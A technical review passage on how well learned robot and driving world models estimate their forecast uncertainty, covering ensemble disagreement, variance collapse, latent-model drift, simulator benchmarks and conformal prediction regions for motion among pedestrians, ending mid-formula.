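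The remaining cause is the way the evaluation program runs the model forward. After every step, it averages the five predictions and gives that average to all the heads as their next input. In the earlier example of five networks that misjudge a car's speed, the forecast positions have a standard deviation of 5.7 m after 8 s if each network runs on its own predictions. If all five restart from the average every tenth of a second, the standard deviation is 0.07 m at every step. When Singh let each head of the ETH model run on its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

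Li and colleagues describe their uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons", which is not true of forecasts made with this averaging. During controller training, the public code instead passes on one head's prediction for each imagined robot. Singh did not test that version, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

### A variance that training drives to zero

Each head also outputs a standard deviation, σ, for the randomness of the robot's own motion. The loss function would have produced low values of σ in any environment, so the low values that Li and colleagues found don't support their conclusion that the environment had little randomness.

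To train a head that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the code draws a random number ε from a standard bell curve and forms the sample μ + σε. It then squares the distance between this sample and the recorded value y. Expanding the square gives (μ − y)² + 2σε(μ − y) + σ²ε². Over many draws, ε averages zero and ε² averages one, so

average loss = (μ − y)² + σ².

The first term doesn't contain σ, so training can always lower the loss by making σ smaller, even for a very erratic robot. The log score avoids this because it is best on average when σ matches the typical error.

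Singh confirmed this on artificial data with a known amount of noise. The predicted σ was 22 times too small under ETH's loss, but 0.98 times the true value under the log score, an unused option in the public code. In the original ETH model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error one step ahead.

The collapse didn't directly harm the walking controllers, because the penalty uses only the disagreement, but it leaves RWM-U without a working estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Switching to the log score did not fix this for the robot data, because σ then came out almost the same for every input. The fault seems uncommon. Singh inspected 13 public programs related to PETS, the ensemble method this kind of output comes from, and found only one that could train such an output with this loss.

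### What rescaling repairs

If disagreement is too small by a known factor at each horizon, multiplying it by that factor should correct it. Singh estimated one multiplier for each of six horizons from nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, holding out each episode in turn. For the ETH model, the share of outcomes within one rescaled standard deviation came within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon.

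Large errors were still more common than predicted. At 100 steps, 16% of outcomes fell outside two rescaled standard deviations, compared with the 5% expected from a bell curve. A multiplier widens a bell curve without changing its shape, so it can't correct both the middle and the tails.

The results were weaker for Singh's own models on episodes they had not trained on. Pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right, but when Singh applied each multiplier to one held-out unit at one horizon, coverage was acceptable in only 72 of 180 cases. Intervals that were too wide in some cases offset ones that were too narrow in others, as in Gneiting and colleagues' example of three students whose flawed forecasts look calibrated when pooled. Because a robot acts on one forecast at a time, the pooled figure gives little assurance that the interval it relies on is the right width.

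### No working alarm

A robot could tolerate a poor forecast if it had a warning in time. Singh looked for a signal that would show, during a rollout, when the forecast had become worse than assuming no change. The signal had to work without the true future state, which a robot wouldn't have.

One candidate measured how far the predicted changes in joint angle differed from those implied by the predicted joint speeds. In a random pair of one bad step and one good step, it was higher at the bad step 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The growth rate at each step did no better than guessing, while the step count alone reached 64%.

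These signals failed partly because a forecast can be internally consistent and still wrong. If a model predicts that the robot turns left when it actually turns right, the predicted joint angles and speeds may still agree perfectly. Forcing the predicted angles to follow the predicted speeds more than doubled the error, because the relation between them is only approximate at 50 steps a second.

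Singh also tried restarting the forecast from the true state a limited number of times. Restarting when the joint check gave a high reading left 10% more error at 368 steps than restarting at regular intervals. Rescaled ensemble disagreement ranked whole rollouts well, but using it to trigger restarts within a rollout didn't beat regular restarts either.

### More accurate simulators and worse walkers

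Singh built a physics model of ANYmal D by hand to test controllers without a real robot. In this model, ETH's own controller fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. Singh then used ETH's training code to train new controllers inside different learned simulators and tested them in the physics model.

Two controllers trained inside the original ETH model walked, but fell in 31% and 35% of episodes. Both trained for 500 rounds, a fifth of the number in ETH's papers. Controllers trained inside three of Singh's rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, even though they had earned more imagined reward.

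The recording used to train the rebuilt simulators contains no falls, and at most 0.2% of the episodes they simulated ended in one. A controller practicing in them could therefore move recklessly and almost never fall. These simulators had only one output head, so there was no disagreement between heads to penalize. Using five heads and penalizing their disagreement produced one controller that stood still and another that fell every time.

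Singh next trained simulators on 6 million steps from the physics model, including falls. The best one forecast the physics model's motion more accurately than the ETH model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet when ETH's reliable controller ran inside it, 39% of imagined episodes ended in a fall, compared with none inside the ETH model. This is weak evidence against large datasets, because Singh later found that the training had weighted the state variables badly and covered at most a fifth of the data.

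In a better-controlled experiment, Singh took 18 copies of the working ETH model, each trained slightly further on data from the physics model, and tested them with 40 controllers. All 18 were more accurate than the original at 1 and 8 steps, but 13 produced controllers that failed. With the original training settings, 20 further updates were enough to stop the controllers from walking.

Only 2 of the 18 copies were also more accurate at 100 steps. The experiment therefore shows that better short-range accuracy can accompany worse walking, but it gives much less evidence about how long-range accuracy relates to walking. The registered test of whether 100-step error predicts walking came out as "not settled".

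The most useful check was to run ETH's controller inside each simulator before training a new controller. Singh measured how well ETH's controller followed commands and how much the five heads disagreed. The two measures had rank correlations of about 0.8 with the later walking scores. But every simulator in the comparison was derived from the ETH model, so both measures may mainly reflect how much each copy had changed from it. The check also requires a controller that already works.

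All of Singh's results come from simulated data and tests of one robot with one gait on flat ground. ETH's controllers walked on two real robots, which is much stronger evidence that the method can produce a usable controller. The two sets of results are compatible because ETH tuned λ until the robots walked, which can work even if the disagreement is too large or too small. ETH Zurich's project page refers to "calibrated uncertainty", but a successful walk doesn't show that 68% of outcomes fall within one stated standard deviation. The two sets of results agree on missing falls, since ETH's scores dropped when real recordings, which rarely include falls, made up more of the training data.

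### When a ranking is enough

The reward penalty depends on the size of the disagreement as well as its ranking, because it subtracts disagreement from a reward measured in other units. If the size is wrong by a constant factor, λ can correct for it. For example, if disagreement is 6.6 times too small everywhere, a λ that is 6.6 times larger gives the same penalty.

But a λ that works for one model may not work for another. With ETH's controller running in each, the heads of the original model disagreed by 0.46 on average, and those of the simulators Singh trained on physics data disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04. Keeping λ at 1 in Singh's simulators therefore penalized the controller roughly as much as a λ of 2.3 to 4.4 would have in the original model. ETH's robots already stood still at a λ of 2.0. In one of Singh's simulators, the controller learned to end each imagined episode after a single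 step, because the penalty exceeded any reward it could get by walking. Singh suspects that the larger disagreement caused this but hasn't tested it by adjusting λ.

No single λ can correct a shortfall that grows from a factor of 6.6 to 31 along the rollout. Whether this matters depends on what the penalty is for. In the earlier method that RWM-U builds on, the penalty covers the model's one-step error at each state the controller visits, so it doesn't need to account for accumulated error. If the penalty is meant to keep the controller away from the unreliable ends of long rollouts, its shortfall there is nearly five times as large as at the start. Neither ETH nor Singh has tested whether a calibrated penalty produces robots that walk better.

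To keep a safe distance, a robot needs to know the actual size of its error. Suppose a robot plans to stop 30 cm from the edge of a platform, and its model predicts a standard deviation of 2 cm for the stopping point. The margin appears to be 15 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is 31 times larger, or 62 cm, the robot has about a 31% chance of going over the edge. This is only an illustration, because Singh's factor of 31 is an average over 45 state numbers, and position isn't one of them.

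Rescaling would show that a 30 cm margin is too small, but not how large the margin should be. If the robot is allowed to go over the edge only once in 1,000 attempts, choosing a margin requires knowing how often very large errors occur. Singh's rescaled intervals already understated errors expected once in 20 forecasts, and 20 independent trajectories are too few to estimate how often a one-in-1,000 error happens.

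## Driving and control from camera images with recurrent latent models

The dynamics model of ANYmal D forecasts 45 quantities with a direct physical meaning, such as joint angles. But even a small color camera image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and no single one gives a quantity such as the distance to the car ahead. Many models that forecast from images therefore compress each image into a latent state and run the rollout on that. This saves computing time but makes errors harder to notice, because a latent state isn't in meters or degrees.

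The *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a widely used design. It forecasts in latent space with a deterministic memory and a random part. The Dreamer series of programs, which learn control from images, train their controllers inside RSSM rollouts.

### How an RSSM forecasts

An RSSM describes the situation at step t with two sets of numbers. The memory, h, carries information from earlier steps. The random latent state, z, is a draw from a probability distribution, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that it represents uncertainty and alternative futures. At each step the model does three things, where a is the action, o is the camera image and "~" means "drawn at random from":

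1. It updates the memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. It forecasts the latent state from the memory alone: z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t).
3. When the new image arrives, it replaces the forecast with a corrected estimate: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, o_t).

Researchers call the forecast in step 2 the *prior* and the corrected estimate in step 3 the *posterior*. A rollout repeats steps 1 and 2 and skips step 3, because future images don't exist yet. Other networks, called decoders, can convert h and z into an image or the reward the controller would earn.

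Training uses recorded drives or trials, where every image is available. It adjusts the networks so that the decoder can reproduce each image from the corrected estimate and the forecast distribution p comes close to the corrected distribution q. Each comparison of p with q starts from the corrected estimate one step earlier. Standard training therefore tests the forecast only one step ahead, but a planner may use it for 15 or 50 steps without a correction.

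The spread of p is the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. A plain RSSM does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, so researchers often add an ensemble of small networks that each predict the next latent state, and use their disagreement as the estimate.

### Too much randomness at each step

Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that recurrent state space models (RSSMs) overestimate aleatoric uncertainty because they never revise an earlier estimate in light of later images. For example, suppose a van hides a parked car and the model first estimates that the lane is empty. When the next few images reveal the car, the model can't correct that estimate, so it learns from them that cars sometimes appear from nowhere.

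Becker and Neumann confirmed the effect on an artificial linear system with four state variables, using 1,000 sequences of 50 steps. Training that allowed revision recovered the true noise variance of 0.01. Training under the RSSM's assumptions produced a much larger variance and about ten times as much error in the learned law of motion.

The excess randomness seems to help when a controller learns inside the model. It keeps the forecasts from being overconfident in states with little data, as epistemic uncertainty does in methods such as PETS. When Becker and Neumann added a network that let the RSSM use later images during training, its controllers got worse, and adding Monte Carlo dropout didn't fix the problem. They acknowledge that the added network may have been poorly designed, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

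Their own model, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN), replaces the RSSM's correction step with a Kalman update, a standard formula for combining a forecast with a measurement. If P is the variance of the forecast and R the variance of the measurement, then

new estimate = forecast + K · (measurement − forecast), with K = P/(P + R).

Suppose the model forecasts that the car ahead is 20 m away, with a variance of 4 m², and a clear image gives a distance of 23 m, with a variance R of 1 m². Then the gain K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 22.4 m. If something blocks most of the view and R rises to 36 m², K falls to 0.1 and the new estimate is 20.3 m, close to the forecast. When there is no image, the model skips the update. The VRKN applies this formula to latent codes rather than distances, and a network estimates R from each image. During training, a backward pass also revises earlier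 estimates using later images. Monte Carlo dropout is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

On standard simulated tasks, where almost nothing is random, controllers based on the VRKN matched those based on the RSSM, but only when the VRKN used dropout. The VRKN did better when Becker and Neumann added noise to the actions and hid parts of the image behind drifting discs or sliding walls. It also did better when it received only one image in every four to eight, and when it had to combine infrequent images with frequent measurements of the robot's own body. Such conditions are common in driving, where trucks block the view and sensors run at different rates. The tests measured the controllers' reward, not coverage, so they show that the VRKN's uncertainty is more useful than the RSSM's, but not that it is calibrated on images.

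### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Too much aleatoric uncertainty can make a planner overcautious. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty can cause the more dangerous error of too little caution. They trained RSSMs from images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each task had five training runs of a million steps. Alongside each RSSM, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state.

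To measure the true error, they added a decoder that translates latent states into body positions. They ran the model forward for 50 steps, with the controller choosing actions from the predicted states. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions. For each training run, they used ten familiar starting states, where the five networks' predictions differed least, and ten unfamiliar ones, where they differed most.

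When the model received an image at every step, its forecasts stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones. Without images, the error grew from both kinds of start. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high and quickly fell to the same low level, so a planner that used disagreement to judge reliability would have rated the forecast as more reliable as it became less accurate.

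Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, meaning that rollouts drift toward latent states that the training data cover well, whether or not the real system goes there. For example, a rollout might start from an image taken while the car slides sideways on ice, which is rare in the training data. A few steps later, the rollout may have returned to ordinary driving in lane. The five networks were trained on plenty of such driving, so their predictions agree. Their disagreement measures uncertainty only about the next step from the current imagined state, so it can't reveal that the rollout should never have reached that state.

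The same drift can make the forecasts too optimistic. In rollouts without images, the RSSMs consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. This is probably because a partly trained controller collects most of the data, so the best-covered states are mostly ones where the robot is doing well. Subtracting disagreement from the reward, as Li and colleagues did for ANYmal D, would do little to correct this, because disagreement is low in those states.

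Models that forecast directly measured states tend to fail more visibly. Berger and colleagues ran an ensemble of these models on a similar simulated cheetah. From an unfamiliar starting state, the predictions became unstable, and the ensemble's members disagreed strongly while the error grew. For the quadruped, disagreement also rose with the error but was far too small. The cheetah comparison covers one task, and the two models differ in design and training as well as in their inputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting in latent space.

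The evidence for the attractor itself is visual. Berger and colleagues projected the latent states into two dimensions, plotted the average direction of movement at each point, and saw rollouts from unfamiliar starting states join the main flow. They did this for the best training run on each task and call the results "observations rather than definitive findings". The measurements of error and disagreement don't depend on these plots.

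The choice of starting states may exaggerate part of the result. When states are picked for unusually high disagreement, disagreement will tend to fall afterward, even in a model with no attractor. But Berger and colleagues picked the familiar starts for unusually low disagreement, so the same effect should have made it rise from there. It stayed flat while the error grew, so selection can't explain why disagreement didn't increase with the error.

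Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how an RSSM learns its latent states, and that a better uncertainty estimate alone won't solve it. They list Becker and Neumann's approach as one possible remedy to investigate. The finding matters beyond training because some safety filters use disagreement in an RSSM to decide when to override a plan.

### An obstacle that fades from the forecast

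Another way to test an RSSM is to track one safety-relevant fact through the rollout, such as whether an obstacle is ahead. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained an RSSM on 96,000 frames of expert driving in the CARLA simulator. The model takes in a 64-by-64-pixel image and four numbers, including speed and distance from the lane center. A planner compares 500 possible action sequences at a time by rolling the model forward 12 to 15 steps.

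Kwon and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a small network that uses the latent state to score how likely an obstacle is to be present. They tested it on 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, first using state estimates corrected by images and then using imagined states increasingly late in the rollout.

They evaluated the probe by its *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that it gives a random obstacle sequence a higher score than a random clear one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC measures only ranking, not whether the scores are correct as probabilities.

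| Latent state | AUC of the probe | Gap between average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by the current image | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| After 5 imagined steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| After 10 imagined steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| After 15 imagined steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

The probe ranked 15% of pairs wrongly with an image and 29% after 15 imagined steps. Nearly half of this increase came at the first step.

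Disagreement among the RSSM's five prediction heads gave no warning. It separated obstacle sequences from clear ones no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. Disagreement isn't meant to detect obstacles, and it would also be low in a model that forecast them perfectly. But this model loses important information in the obstacle sequences, so a useful warning signal should be higher there. The heads probably agree because they all start from the same imagined state, and once that state no longer contains the obstacle, an open road is the natural prediction.

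The decline in the probe's AUC has other possible explanations. Kwon and colleagues trained the probe only on corrected states, so it may miss obstacles that imagined states still encode. They argue that this mismatch would cause a single drop at the first step rather than a steady decline. That assumes the mismatch stays constant, but imagined states may become less like corrected ones along the rollout. The study also had no labels showing whether an obstacle would still be ahead after the imagined actions. If the car would have passed it by then, a lower score from the probe would be correct. Training a probe on imagined states with matching labels would settle both questions.

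The driving results are harder to interpret. When the planner received the obstacles' exact coordinates from the simulator, which a real car wouldn't have, the car avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 drives. Without the coordinates, it avoided none of nine obstacles. Sharper images, images with depth, and a planning score that penalized obstacle-like latent states all left avoidance at 0%.

The test that removed the coordinates also removed five other aids, including a reflex that steered the car away and a set of ready-made maneuvers, so the zero result doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. The horizon may also have been too short. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, 15 one-frame steps last 0.75 s. A car at 50 km/h covers about 10 m in that time but needs about 14 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so even a perfect forecast could have shown the collision too late for the car to stop.

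The planner also favored actions with high disagreement, because its scoring rule rewarded gathering information. If disagreement had been high near obstacles, the planner would have favored moving toward them. The study therefore doesn't test how a cautious planner would have used the same signal.

All the results come from one trained model and a few fixed routes with stationary obstacles. The study is best read as a case in which an RSSM detected an obstacle, lost much of the information about it within a second of imagined driving, and gave no sign of the loss. It doesn't show how often this happens in other driving models.

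### What companies publish about their driving simulators

Companies now build much larger *world models*, which are learned models that simulate an environment. Most recent ones for driving generate video. Engineers use them mainly to test driving software before it reaches the road, not to forecast motion inside the car. Calibration matters for them too, because if other cars cut in less often in the simulator than on real roads, the software will look safer than it is.

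Waymo (2026) built its Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to generate both camera images and lidar measurements. It can simulate a tornado or an elephant on the road, and engineers can replay a recorded drive along a different route. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and offers a more efficient version for long scenes. Its announcement gives no error rates or calibration figures.

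The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) from the British company Wayve describes a model intended for developing, training and evaluating driving systems. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that simulated tests with the model's successor, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving and that the rejection rate of synthetic tests fell fivefold. A close match with real results would be valuable evidence, but it wouldn't show whether rare events occur at the right rate. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to find out whether such models can be used in formal safety evaluation, according to EVMagz.

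*HelloWorld* (2026) lists tests of visual quality, response to controls, consistency between cameras, robustness when the model runs on its own output, speed and lidar generation. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a model for a production car's seven cameras, lists tests of generation quality, reconstruction and usefulness for other tasks. Neither list includes calibration.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) applies a more demanding check by testing driving software inside a generated world. On recorded frames, the software planned almost the same path from the simulator's version of an image as from the original. The endpoints of its 4 s plans differed by a median of 0.15 m, and its decision to go or stop matched on 99.0% of frames. This is good evidence that the software responds to the generated images much as it does to real ones. The simulations can't show how other drivers would behave,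 because those drivers follow their recorded paths.

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested how well the worlds generated by two openly available driving models, Vista and Epona, respond to the car's own actions. They gave each model a path to follow, generated video and used another network to estimate the path that the video showed.

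| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Visual error score (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Commanded maneuver carried out | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time until the average distance exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista looked slightly more realistic but followed commands much less well, so visual quality was a poor guide to usefulness in testing. The times in the last row are generous because Oefinger and colleagues averaged the distance over the whole path up to each time. This average grew roughly in proportion to time, so the distance at the end of the path is about twice as large. After 1.6 s, Vista's simulated car was therefore typically almost a full lane from where it should have been. Part of this error comes from the network that estimated the paths, which was off by 0.77 m on real video.

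Oefinger and colleagues propose that developers build trust in such a simulator in stages. Developers would first show that the simulated world responds to actions, then state the conditions and horizon for which the simulator is valid and make it reject anything outside them. Finally, they would provide evidence that results in the simulator match results on the road. Oefinger and colleagues name ensemble disagreement as one way to detect unfamiliar conditions, but the findings on RSSMs suggest that developers should check its reliability at every horizon before using it.

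*CaliBench* (2026) tests calibration directly, though on general video models rather than driving models. Six models, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, each generated 32 videos for each of nine scenes with a known spread of outcomes, such as a roulette wheel. The videos concentrated on a few outcomes instead of reproducing the true spread. A driving simulator with this fault might almost always show a car pulling out of a driveway, and so rarely test the driving software on a car that stops. With 32 videos per scene, the test can detect only large errors.

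*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) develops an uncertainty estimate for generated video and calls it calibrated because videos with higher uncertainty tend to be less accurate. This shows that the estimate ranks videos by error, but, as with ANYmal D, the size of the estimated uncertainty could still be wrong.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) conclude in a Stanford University policy brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use. They also warn against training and testing a system in the same world model. If cars skid less easily in the model's rain than in real rain, driving software trained in it may learn to drive too fast on wet roads and still pass every simulated test.

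## Prediction regions with coverage guarantees for motion among people

A robot moving through a crowd needs an estimate of how far a pedestrian may stray from the forecast path. Ensembles, predicted variances and latent models often get this distance wrong. Conformal prediction uses the forecaster's errors on held-out data to set the distance, and its coverage guarantee holds even if the forecaster is poor. But the guarantee depends on the people near the robot behaving like the people in that data.

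### How the guarantee works

Suppose a robot forecasts where a pedestrian will be in one second. In *split* conformal prediction, engineers train the forecaster on some recorded walks and set aside n others for calibration. For each calibration walk, they compute a *score*, here the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.

A new pedestrian then appears, with a score that is still unknown. The proof in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the n + 1 walks are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. If no two scores are equal, the chance that it is at most the k-th smallest calibration score is k/(n + 1).

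To allow a miss rate of δ, the engineers choose

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. They draw a circle around the forecast with the k-th smallest score as its radius. The chance that the pedestrian ends up inside is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. With 99 walks and a 10% allowance, k is 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error and the coverage is exactly 90%.

The proof doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve or the forecaster to be accurate, though a bad forecaster makes the circles large. Walks drawn independently from the same population are exchangeable, but successive positions in one walk are not, because errors usually grow with time. Each recorded walk must therefore count as a single case.

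### From one position to a whole path

A robot that plans 20 steps ahead needs all 20 circles to contain the person's actual position. One way to limit the chance of a miss is to calibrate each step separately and divide the allowed chance equally among the steps. The chance that at least one circle misses is at most the sum of the 20 individual chances, so a total of 5% allows 0.25% per step.

The method needs many recordings to give a finite radius. If the rank k exceeds n, the number of calibration trajectories, no calibration score has that rank and the radius is infinite. The radius is finite only if k ≤ n, which is equivalent to n + 1 ≥ 1/δ. With δ = 0.0025, 1/δ is 400, so the method needs at least 399 calibration trajectories.

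The alternative is to give each trajectory one score. Engineers divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step, and take the largest of the 20 results. This single score gets the full 5% allowance, so n + 1 must be at least 20 and 19 trajectories are enough. If the threshold is 2.5 and the typical errors are 5 cm at the first step and 60 cm at the last, the circles have radii of 12.5 cm and 1.5 m. Without the division, the late errors would set a single radius for every step, and the robot would have to stay about 1.5 m away from the pedestrian's predicted position even a fraction of a second ahead.

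The table shows how much larger the regions become, assuming that the errors in each of two directions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and that calibration data are ample.

| Steps ahead | Trajectories needed, allowance divided | Radius, allowance divided | Trajectories needed, one score | Radius, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.45σ | 19 | 2.45σ |
| 20 | 399 | 3.46σ | 19 | 2.45σ to 3.45σ |
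| 80 | 1,599 | 3.84σ | 19 | 2.45σ to 3.83σ |

Dividing the allowance over 20 steps makes each circle 41% wider than a circle for one step, which doubles its area. Using one score for the whole path keeps the radius at 2.45σ if each pedestrian's error stays the same number of standard deviations throughout. If errors are independent from step to step, the circles are almost as large as when the allowance is divided. Errors in motion forecasts usually persist, so using one score often makes the circles meaningfully smaller.

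Nineteen trajectories are the fewest that make the circles finite, but the threshold is then the largest score, which varies a great deal between sets of recordings.

### A planner that stays outside the circles

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built a planner using prediction regions that divide the allowed failure probability among the forecast steps. Each time it plans, it forecasts every pedestrian's path with Social LSTM, a recurrent network run forward on its own predictions. It then looks for the route that minimizes its planning objective while keeping a required safety distance from all the circles around the forecast positions. It carries out the first action, observes the pedestrians again and replans. When several people are present, the score is the largest forecast error among them, so one radius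 covers everyone.

The safety theorem states that the robot keeps the required distance throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, under three conditions:

- The pedestrians come from the same distribution as the calibration walks.
- The robot's actions don't change how they move.
- The planner finds an acceptable route at every step.

The proof is that if the pedestrian is within the radius of the forecast position, and the robot is at least the radius plus the safety distance from that position, then the two are at least the safety distance apart.

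The proof uses only the circles for one step ahead, because the robot makes a new plan after each step. The circles for later steps help the planner avoid dead ends. A second theorem covers a robot that plans once, without observing again. This theorem needs the circles for every step, and the robot has to allow for much larger ones. In the tests, that robot averaged 414 on the planning objective, which mainly reflected speed and for which lower is better, compared with 367 for the robot that replanned.

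The first test used three simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 walks for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. Forecasts covered 20 steps, or 2.5 s. The 5% allowed failure rate was split evenly across the steps, so the radius of the prediction circles at each step was the fifth largest of the 2,000 calibration errors. The pedestrians stayed inside the circles at all 20 steps in 498 of the 500 test walks, or 99.6%. The requirement was 95%, so the circles were larger than necessary.

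In the second test, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues present this as confirming the theorem, but they departed from its conditions in three ways:

- Each run had 60 planning steps, but they divided the allowance by only 30. The sum over 60 steps is 10%, which guarantees 90% rather than 95%.
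- For each look-ahead time they used the smallest radius they had calculated at any point in the run.
- They let the planner break the distance rule at a cost, so that it would always find a route.

Dividing the allowed failure probability by 60 requires at least 1,199 calibration walks. The 1,500 available would have been enough, but every radius would then have equaled the largest recorded error. One violation in 100 runs is encouraging, though it is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 5%. The pedestrians in both tests followed walks collected beforehand, so the condition that they don't react to the robot was automatically met.

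The condition that a route always exists is also hard to meet. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) gives an example in which the planner of Lindemann and colleagues ran out of acceptable routes because a pedestrian's region covered the robot's destination. Their theorem doesn't cover what happens after that. Stopping can also be dangerous, since the Cruise car that stopped in a San Francisco intersection was hit there. The 2024 paper describes a later planner designed to keep finding routes. Its smaller regions contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for the regions of Lindemann and colleagues.

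### Smaller regions from the same recordings

Some of the same researchers then tried to reduce the regions' excess size. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave each trajectory one score, its largest weighted error across all time steps. They used an optimizer to find the weights, adding up to one, that make the 95% threshold as small as possible. Late steps usually get small weights, and so larger circles, because their errors are larger.

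The optimizer must not use the recordings that later set the threshold. If it did, the weights would fit those recordings better than a new trajectory, which would then no longer be exchangeable with them. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore used 50 of their 646 calibration walks to choose the weights and the other 596 to set the threshold.

Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, all 20 circles held for 95.6% of test walks, compared with 99.5% when the allowance was divided. The target was 95%, so dividing the allowance produced only about a tenth of the permitted misses. In a second test, on the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%.

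The regions shrank more for the pedestrians than for the jet, which Cleaveland and colleagues attribute to rare, very large errors in the pedestrian forecasts. When the allowance is divided, each radius has to cover all but the worst 0.25% of errors. With such large errors, that radius can be far larger than one that covers all but the worst 5%.

Using more recordings to set the weights can shrink the regions, but it makes their coverage more variable because fewer recordings remain to set the threshold. For the jet, using 400 of the 1,000 recordings for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller but raised the standard deviation of the coverage from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

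### A robot arm working beside a hand

A method can have good coverage on test data without being conformal. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a worker's hand position so that a robot arm can keep its distance. Its recurrent network predicts a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the palm's position over the next second, in 30 steps. At 1 s the forecast was off by 7.3 cm on average, compared with 18.9 cm for simple extrapolation.

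| Stated coverage at 1 s | Observed coverage |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90.7% |
| 95% | 94.3% |
| 99% | 97.6% |

These intervals come from the bell curve that the network predicts. Busellato and colleagues used held-out data only to check them, so the intervals are not conformal and their coverage is not guaranteed. The match at 90% and 95% was observed on one dataset. At 99%, the hand was outside the interval 2.4 times as often as stated, so large errors were more common than expected from a bell curve.

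The dataset also provides less evidence than its number of sequences suggests. It has more than 33,000 one-second sequences but only 160,000 samples. At 30 samples a second, that is about 90 minutes of motion, so the sequences must overlap heavily.

Making the intervals conformal would be simple. Engineers would divide each error on separate recordings by the spread the network predicted for it, rank these ratios, and multiply new predicted spreads by the ratio at the appropriate rank. The intervals would still be wider where the network is less certain, and the 99% intervals would contain the hand at least 99% of the time on average.

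The arm's controller sets its margin by adding an extra distance to a fixed minimum, rather than by using the 90%, 95% or 99% intervals. The extra distance is the network's predicted uncertainty along the line between hand and arm, multiplied by a tuning weight and capped at the fixed minimum, so the total margin is at most twice that minimum. The controller can also break the margin, incurring a penalty, when it has no better option.

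Busellato and colleagues first tested the arm with a wooden hand that a second robot moved upward in sudden jerks, with five runs per setting. A controller that reacted only to the hand's current position broke the safety limit an average of 43 times per run, and one that used a forecast without uncertainty broke it 13.3 times. The new controller averaged 8.4 violations with an uncertainty weight of zero and 0.2 with a weight of 5. In three runs with a human operator, the reactive controller averaged 94.3 violations, the controller that used a forecast without uncertainty averaged 34.3, and the new controller averaged 2.

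Allowing for uncertainty clearly helped, but Busellato and colleagues didn't test a larger constant margin, which might have helped just as much. With a weight of 5, the extra distance reaches its cap whenever the predicted uncertainty exceeds a fifth of the fixed minimum, so the margin may have been at its maximum much of the time. The results therefore don't show that the coverage figures made the arm safer.

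### Right on average, wrong in rare cases

In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann and Deshmukh explain that the conformal guarantee is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases. An engineer has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives may be above or below the target. With 19 calibration trajectories and a 95% target, there is about a 1 in 7 chance that the true coverage is below 90%. With 2,000 trajectories, the true coverage will usually be within a percentage point of 95%.

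Engineers can guard against an unlucky set by calibrating to a stricter level. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 1 − δ, they can replace the allowance δ with

δ − √(ln 20 / 2n).

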